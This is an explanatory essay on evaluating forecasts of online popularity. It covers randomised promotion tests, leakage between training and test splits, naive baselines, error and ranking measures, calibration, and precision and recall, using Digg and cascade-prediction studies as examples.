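In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested how far false popularity could sustain itself. They showed some of their 12,207 participants a list of songs with the true popularity order reversed. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted. A mistaken forecast can therefore help an item succeed without guaranteeing that it will.

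To measure how much a forecast helps cause the popularity it predicts, a site can promote a random selection of items with low forecasts and hold back a random selection with high ones. The table shows invented average final counts from such a test.

| | Promoted | Not promoted |
|---|---|---|
| High forecast | 900 | 60 |
| Low forecast | 600 | 40 |

If the site always followed the model, it would have only the 900 and the 40 to compare, and the model's picks would seem 22.5 times as popular as the rest. The lottery shows that promotion multiplies an item's votes by 15, while items with high forecasts get only 1.5 times as many votes as other items with the same exposure. Multiplying these two factors gives the 22.5.

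The site can keep the lottery small to limit the votes it loses by putting weak items on the front page. For example, an item with a high forecast might have a 95% chance of promotion and one with a low forecast a 5% chance. A simple average of the promoted items' final counts would then mostly reflect items with high forecasts. To correct for this, the site divides each promoted item's final count by its chance of promotion, adds up the results, and divides the total by the number of items in the lottery, including those it didn't promote. This estimates what the average count would have been if the site had promoted every item.

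Even a randomised test of promotion doesn't isolate the effect of early votes, because promotion also gives an item more views directly. To separate the two effects, the site could promote randomly chosen items for an hour, return them to the normal ranking, and compare their later votes with those of items that weren't chosen. Any lasting gain would come from the votes, comments and links collected during that hour. However, some users will already have seen the promoted items, which could hide part of the gain.

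Promoting one item also takes views from others, so comparing promoted and unpromoted items can exaggerate how many votes promotion adds across the site. To avoid this, the site can randomise users instead of items and give each group its own counts and rankings, as Salganik and colleagues did in Music Lab. This requires a large audience. They needed more than 14,000 people to study 48 songs.

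## Testing a forecast against what happened

A forecast's accuracy can be measured on past items whose final counts are known, although finding out whether the forecast helped cause an item's popularity takes an experiment. To measure accuracy, the forecaster sets the final counts aside, makes forecasts from the early data, and checks them against those counts. The choice of which items to test and what to compare the method with can make a poor method look good.

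### Fix the target, the moment and the items

Someone who picks the threshold for "popular" after seeing the results can pick one that suits the method. Lerman and Galstyan raised their threshold from 500 votes to 520 because of two borderline items, and Lerman and Hogg later used 505 and 500 on data from the same month. These changes are small, but a forecaster who tries 20 thresholds and reports only the best result will often make the method look better than it is. The meme study, *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, avoided this problem by calculating its threshold for "viral" from the training posts alone and applying it unchanged to the test posts.

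A forecast may use only data that was available at the forecasting moment. Researchers can easily break this rule by accident. If a researcher downloads an author's karma a month after a post went viral, the figure includes the votes from that post. A model given this figure will seem to predict the post's success from the author's reputation, when the figure is partly a result of that success.

The rule for choosing items should also be one that a forecaster could apply when making the forecast, such as "every post that gets ten votes within six hours." The meme study's rule did not quite meet this condition, because the researchers dropped posts that moderators had removed and posts with less than 24 hours of continuous tracking. These and a few other exclusions cut the collection from 71,040 posts to 46,578. A forecaster working 30 minutes after posting can't know which posts moderators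 will remove, so live results could be worse than the published ones.

### Train on earlier items and test on later ones

A method should learn from one set of items and be tested on another. Hogg and Lerman tested their June 2009 model on 89 items, all from the 100 they had used to set the model's general values, such as how often users visit Digg. They still estimated each item's interest only from its early votes, so the overlap probably helped the forecasts only a little. But the test doesn't show how well the model would do on new items.

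Many researchers split their items at random into training and test sets. Both sets then come from the same weeks, so the method can learn about events, trends and site changes that a real forecaster would not know about yet. In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a random split with one ordered by time, using seven methods for predicting the growth of cascades, including their own, CasTemp. On citations of physics papers, every method's error was 38% to 151% larger under the time-ordered split.

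The ranking of the methods also changed. CasFlow fell from first under the random split to fifth under the time-ordered one, while VNOIP rose from sixth to second and CasTemp from second to first. On the other three datasets, CasTemp came first under both splits, but the order of the methods below it changed.

These figures probably overstate the effect of leakage, the use of information from after the time of the forecast. Peng and colleagues measured error as the squared difference between logarithms. CasFlow's squared error rose by 151%, which means its typical error before squaring rose by about 59%.

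The task changed along with the split. In the random test, the methods used data from a fixed period after each paper appeared to forecast its later citations. In the time-ordered test, they used data collected on all papers during one five-year period to forecast citations in the next, whatever the papers' ages. Some of the extra error may come from the task being harder or simply different. A forecaster of new posts would do better to measure each post's age from its own submission and split the posts by submission date.

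Even a split by date can leak later information into the training data if final counts take a long time to arrive. Szabo and Huberman predicted the 30-day counts of Digg items, training on items from July 1 to September 18, 2007, and testing on items from the next 11 weeks. On September 18, a forecaster would not yet have had 30-day counts for items promoted in the previous 30 days, which is more than a third of the training period. Those counts barely affect a single multiplier, but a model with many inputs could learn a good deal from them. A 30-day gap between the training and test sets solves the problem.

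For YouTube, Szabo and Huberman split the videos at random because all had been uploaded at about the same time. Testing on a random split shows whether a multiplier works for other videos from the same month, but not whether it would still work a month later.

### Compare with simple forecasts

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple rule would do. For a yes-or-no target, the simplest rule is to give the more common answer every time. For a vote count, the forecaster can multiply the early count by a fixed factor or use the average count for the author's past posts.

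Martin and colleagues give several examples of claims that look weaker after this comparison. One research team reported "high accuracy" in predicting which tweets would pass a certain number of retweets, but a naive rule also did extremely well. Another reported a "huge" improvement over its baselines in predicting whether a tweet would be retweeted at all, but its model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still below 50%.

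A simple method can also beat complicated ones. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial cascades and used them to compare seven specialised methods with a small, general-purpose neural network. With the time-ordered split, the network had smaller errors than three of the specialised methods in one scenario and two in the other.

The simple multiplier rule should use the same data as the model it is compared with. If the model uses three hours of votes and the rule uses only one, the comparison mostly measures the value of the two extra hours. The forecaster should also recalculate the multiplier from the training items instead of taking it from an old paper.

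### Measuring the error in a vote count

*Absolute error* is the number of votes by which a forecast missed. *Relative error* is that number divided by the final count. *Logarithmic error* is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the final count, so it depends on their ratio.

| Forecast | Final count | Absolute error | Relative error | Logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
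| 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% | 0.69 (a factor of 2) |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.41 (a factor of 1.5) |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 200% | 1.10 (a factor of 3) |

The first forecast has by far the largest absolute error and the third has almost none, but the third is the worst by the other two measures.

There are also different ways to average the errors. *A Comparison of Methods for Cascade Prediction* (2016) uses these two formulas, among others:

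**average percentage error = average of |forecast − final count| ÷ final count**

**root mean square error = √(average of (forecast − final count)²)**

Squaring the errors gives large misses much more weight. Suppose a method misses 99 items by 100 votes each and one item by 5,000. Its root mean square error is about 510 votes, but its median error of 100 votes better describes how it usually performs.

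Relative error penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates, so when popularity is very hard to predict, a method can get a respectable average error by forecasting low for everything. Logarithmic error removes this advantage by treating a forecast of double the final count and a forecast of half of it as equally bad.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers often add one to both the forecast and the actual count first. Small misses on very low counts still produce large errors. A forecast of three votes for an item that gets one is as bad as a forecast of 2,001 for an item that gets 1,000. On a site where most submissions finish with a vote or two, the average logarithmic error therefore mainly shows how well a method forecasts votes for items that hardly anyone will see. A forecaster interested in popular items should report the errors for those items separately.

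### Measuring a ranking

A reader who wants the best ten posts of the day needs them in the right order and doesn't need their exact counts. Spearman's rank correlation measures the order. The forecaster ranks the items by forecast and again by final count, takes the difference *d* between each item's two ranks, and calculates, if there are no ties:

**rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))**

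Here *n* is the number of items. If a forecast for five items swaps the top two and ranks the rest correctly, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. Swapping only the bottom two would also give 0.90. Rank correlation can therefore be high even if a method is poor at picking out the very best items, which most users of a ranking want. *A Comparison of Methods for Cascade Prediction* also tests this directly by comparing the top tenth of the forecasts with the top tenth of the outcomes.

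Szabo and Huberman thought their forecasts were good enough to estimate advertising revenue, where a certain percentage error is acceptable, but that the large errors in predicted votes would make it harder to rank the most popular items.

A forecast can also improve by one measure and get worse by another. Between promotion and two hours later, the rank correlation for Hogg and Lerman's forecasts of votes from other voters' followers rose from 0.26 to 0.59. But the error in predicting whether an item would get more than the median number of these votes also rose, from 40% to 48%. Half the items are above the median by definition, so 48% is about the error rate of random guessing.

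One possible explanation is that the later forecasts ordered the items better but were generally too high or too low, which would put many items on the wrong side of the median. Chance could also explain the increase of about seven errors in 89 items. A site that wanted a ranking would still prefer the later forecasts, but one that needed a yes or no would have gained nothing by waiting.

### Checking stated probabilities

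Some forecasts give a probability, such as a 10% chance that a post will reach 500 votes. Testing them requires collecting many posts with about the same stated chance and counting how many succeeded, because one outcome can't show whether the probability was right. If 200 posts each had a 10% chance, about 20 should reach 500 votes, and anything from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising. Forecasts that pass this check at every probability are *calibrated*.

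Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 5% of all items become popular, giving every item a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Martin and colleagues describe a similar problem in a Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues. When averaged over tweets of a certain kind, the predicted and actual sizes of cascades matched almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98, but for individual cascades R² was only about 0.34.

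The same check works for ranges. If a method gives a 95% range for each of 89 items, four or five final counts should fall outside their ranges. If 20 do, the ranges are too narrow, even if the method correctly gives wider ranges to less certain forecasts.

Calibration also depends on the base rate, the share of items that become popular. A model trained on front-page items, most of which reach 500 votes, will greatly overestimate the probability that an ordinary new submission will reach 500.

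### Four popular items out of 39

Lerman and Hogg's test on 39 new items from top-ranked Digg users shows why the choice of measure matters. The visibility model and the classifier based on follower votes both used an item's first ten votes to predict whether it would pass 505 votes. The table also includes Digg's own choices and a rule that always answers "no".

| Method | Items picked | Picks that passed 505 | Precision | Recall | Right out of 39 |
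|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility model | 11 | 3 | 27% | 75% | 30 |
| Follower-vote classifier | 14 | 3 | 21% | 75% | 27 |
| Digg's promotions | 13 | 4 | 31% | 100% | 30 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | None | 0% | 35 |

Lerman and Hogg describe the visibility model's 30 correct answers as a 10% improvement over the classifier's 27. Always answering "no" would give even more correct answers, although it would never find a popular item. Accuracy is the wrong measure here because it counts a missed success and a false alarm as equally bad.

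Precision and recall describe the choice better. A reader who opened all 39 items would find four successes, about one in ten. A reader who opened only the 11 items on the visibility model's list would find three of the four, or about one success for every four items opened. The list is worth using if finding a popular item is worth more than the time wasted on 2.7 unpopular ones. For the classifier, the figure is 3.7.

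The test is too small to show that the visibility model is better than the classifier, although it made three fewer mistakes. In the case most favourable to the model, the two methods disagreed on only three items and the model was right each time. If the methods were equally accurate, one of them would still be right all three times a quarter of the time. The evidence that the methods do better than chance is slightly stronger. A random choice of 11 items would include at least three of the four successes about 6% of the time, and a random choice of 14 about 12% of the time.

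Digg's promotions look better than either method's predictions, but Digg based them on more votes, and promotion itself brought in most of the votes an item needed to pass 505 votes.

The classifier's false alarms probably resulted from its training data. It was trained on items that Digg had already promoted, most of which passed the threshold, but only about one in ten items in the new sample did.

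Precision would fall much further in a less select group, where popular submissions are rarer. The visibility model wrongly picked eight of the 35 unpopular items, or 23%. If it kept that error rate and still found three-quarters of the popular submissions in a group of 10,000 where only 1% pass 505 votes, it would pick 75 of the 100 popular ones and about 2,260 of the others. Its precision would be only 3%, making the list nearly useless to a reader, even though its recall and false-alarm rate were unchanged.

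### A test that most items pass

Lerman and Hogg tested predictions of whether each of 178 promoted Digg items would reach 500 votes. They chose this threshold partly because it was close to the median in a larger sample of Digg items, but 137 of the 178 items reached it. The table compares their error rates with that of always predicting that an item will reach 500 votes.

| Method | Wrong with the first 10 votes | Wrong with the first 216 votes |
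|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 23% | 23% |
| Direct extrapolation | 29% | 21% |
| Visibility model, one level of interest | 23% | 12% |
| Visibility model, separate interest for followers and strangers | 18% | 10% |

Even at 216 votes, more than two-fifths of the way to 500, direct extrapolation did only slightly better than always predicting "yes", a rule that uses no votes. Lerman and Hogg report that their full model's advantage over extrapolation was statistically significant. That doesn't show that the model beats "always yes", which did better than extrapolation at ten votes.

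With ten votes, the full model made 32 mistakes, nine fewer than always answering "yes". The two can differ only on items where the model answered "no", so its correct "no" answers must outnumber its wrong ones by nine. If it answered "no" nine times and was right every time, luck is a very poor explanation, since coin flips would do that once in 512 attempts. If it answered "no" 31 times and was right 20 times, coin flips would do at least that well about 7% of the time. The error rate is 18% in both cases, but a table of right and wrong answers for each outcome would show which one occurred.

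Such a table would also show what the model is good for. Most of these items succeeded, so the useful skill is spotting the 41 that would not. A site could use early warnings about weak items to give their front-page places to others, but its operators would need to know what share of the 41 the model found and how many good items it would wrongly reject. The one-interest model made as many mistakes as "always yes". It may have given the same answers, or it may have found 20 weak items and wrongly rejected 20 good ones.

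### Items and votes missing from the test

Szabo and Huberman forecast the popularity only of items that Digg promoted, so their results don't cover the great majority of new submissions. They report that Digg promoted 94,005 items in less than six months, or 7.1% of submissions. That share may be too high, because it implies about 550 promotions a day. The 17,097 items in their analysis come to about 108 a day, close to the hundred or so that Lerman and Hogg reported. At that rate, Digg promoted only about 1.4% of submissions.

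It is unclear whether Szabo and Huberman's published errors include the promoted items that stalled soonest. They write that they set aside these items, 11% of those promoted, and they identified them partly from later counts, which a forecaster would not have after one hour. But their training set of 10,825 items and test set of 6,272 add up to 17,097, the number they had before removing any.

In a simplified example, 89 of 100 items have exactly a sixth of their final votes after one hour, and the other 11 have all of theirs. If the forecaster removes the 11, a multiplier of 6 predicts the rest perfectly. If the forecaster has to include them and can't tell them from the other 89, the multiplier with the smallest squared relative error is 1.92, and the typical error is 71%. Real items vary more within each group, so the contrast would be smaller, but 11% of the items can still account for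 much of the error.

Selection can also happen before the forecaster chooses any data. Lerman and Hogg lost a little under 8% of their 2006 voting data to deleted accounts. If 8% of the votes on an item are missing, its tenth surviving vote is about its eleventh actual vote, so the item seems to have gained votes more slowly than it did. The error is small if the missing votes are spread evenly. It could be larger for items that attracted spammers or people who soon lost interest in Digg, since those users may have been more likely to leave.

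Digg also gave every deleted account the same name, "inactive". A program that didn't check for this would treat thousands of former users as one very active voter. Problems like these are easiest to find by reading the complete records of a few dozen items before calculating anything.

### Test again when the site changes

A forecasting method that did well on last year's items can do badly on new ones, even if the original test was sound. In Lerman and Hogg's model, fitted to 2006 data, new submissions moved down Digg's list at 3.6 pages an hour, so each spent 17 minutes on the first page. In Hogg and Lerman's model for June 2009, they moved at 59.8 pages an hour and spent one minute there. Part of the difference is due to the 2006 data covering only the technology section, but a forecaster who kept using the old value would have greatly overestimated how many people saw each new item.

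Collecting data for longer doesn't solve this. Lerman and Hogg point out that over a long period, a site changes its layout and promotion rule, new users join, and others become inactive. The data then cover several versions of the site, and an average over them may not fit any one version.

The audience and its activity can change quickly even without a redesign. Peng and colleagues divided Twitter data into two-day periods and compared each with the next. Of all the users active in either period, only about 16% were active in both. In their data on product promotions at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, most products stayed active from day to day, but the average number of shares per product rose from 51.8 on the first day to 71.8 on the fourth. A forecast that used the first day's average would have been 28% too low three days later.

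The best protection against a model becoming outdated is to keep testing it. Each week, the forecaster can score the forecasts whose final counts have just arrived and compare them with those of a simple multiplier recalculated on recent items. If both get worse, popularity has probably become harder to predict. If only the complicated model gets worse, it probably relies on something that has changed. When the final count takes 30 days, the count after 24 hours can give an earlier warning. After an announced redesign, it is safer to score old and new items separately from the first day, because an average over both can hide a sudden failure for weeks.

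### Checking a published accuracy figure

A reader who comes across a claim such as "predicts viral posts with 90% accuracy" can check it with these questions:

- **What share of the test items were popular?** If it was 10%, answering "no" every time is also 90% accurate.
- **How many popular items were there?** With only four, one lucky hit changes recall by 25 percentage points.
- **Could someone have chosen the same items at the time of the forecast?** Promoted posts, posts that moderators left up and posts with complete records are all easier to identify afterwards.
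- **Did all the inputs exist by then?** Follower counts, karma and likes are often totals from the day a researcher downloaded them.
- **Were the test items newer than the training items?** There should also be a gap long enough for the training items' final counts to arrive.
- **What did a simple multiplier score on the same items with the same early votes?** If the researchers don't report this, the value of their method is unknown.
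- **Is the error in votes, a percentage or a logarithm, and is it squared?** The same forecasts can give very different figures under each.
- **Does the measure suit the purpose?** Someone making a short list needs precision and recall, someone ranking posts needs to know how accurate the top of the ranking is, and someone selling advertisements needs the error in views or votes.
- **Does the site still show posts in the same way?** If not, the figure describes the old site, and only a new test can show how well the method works now.
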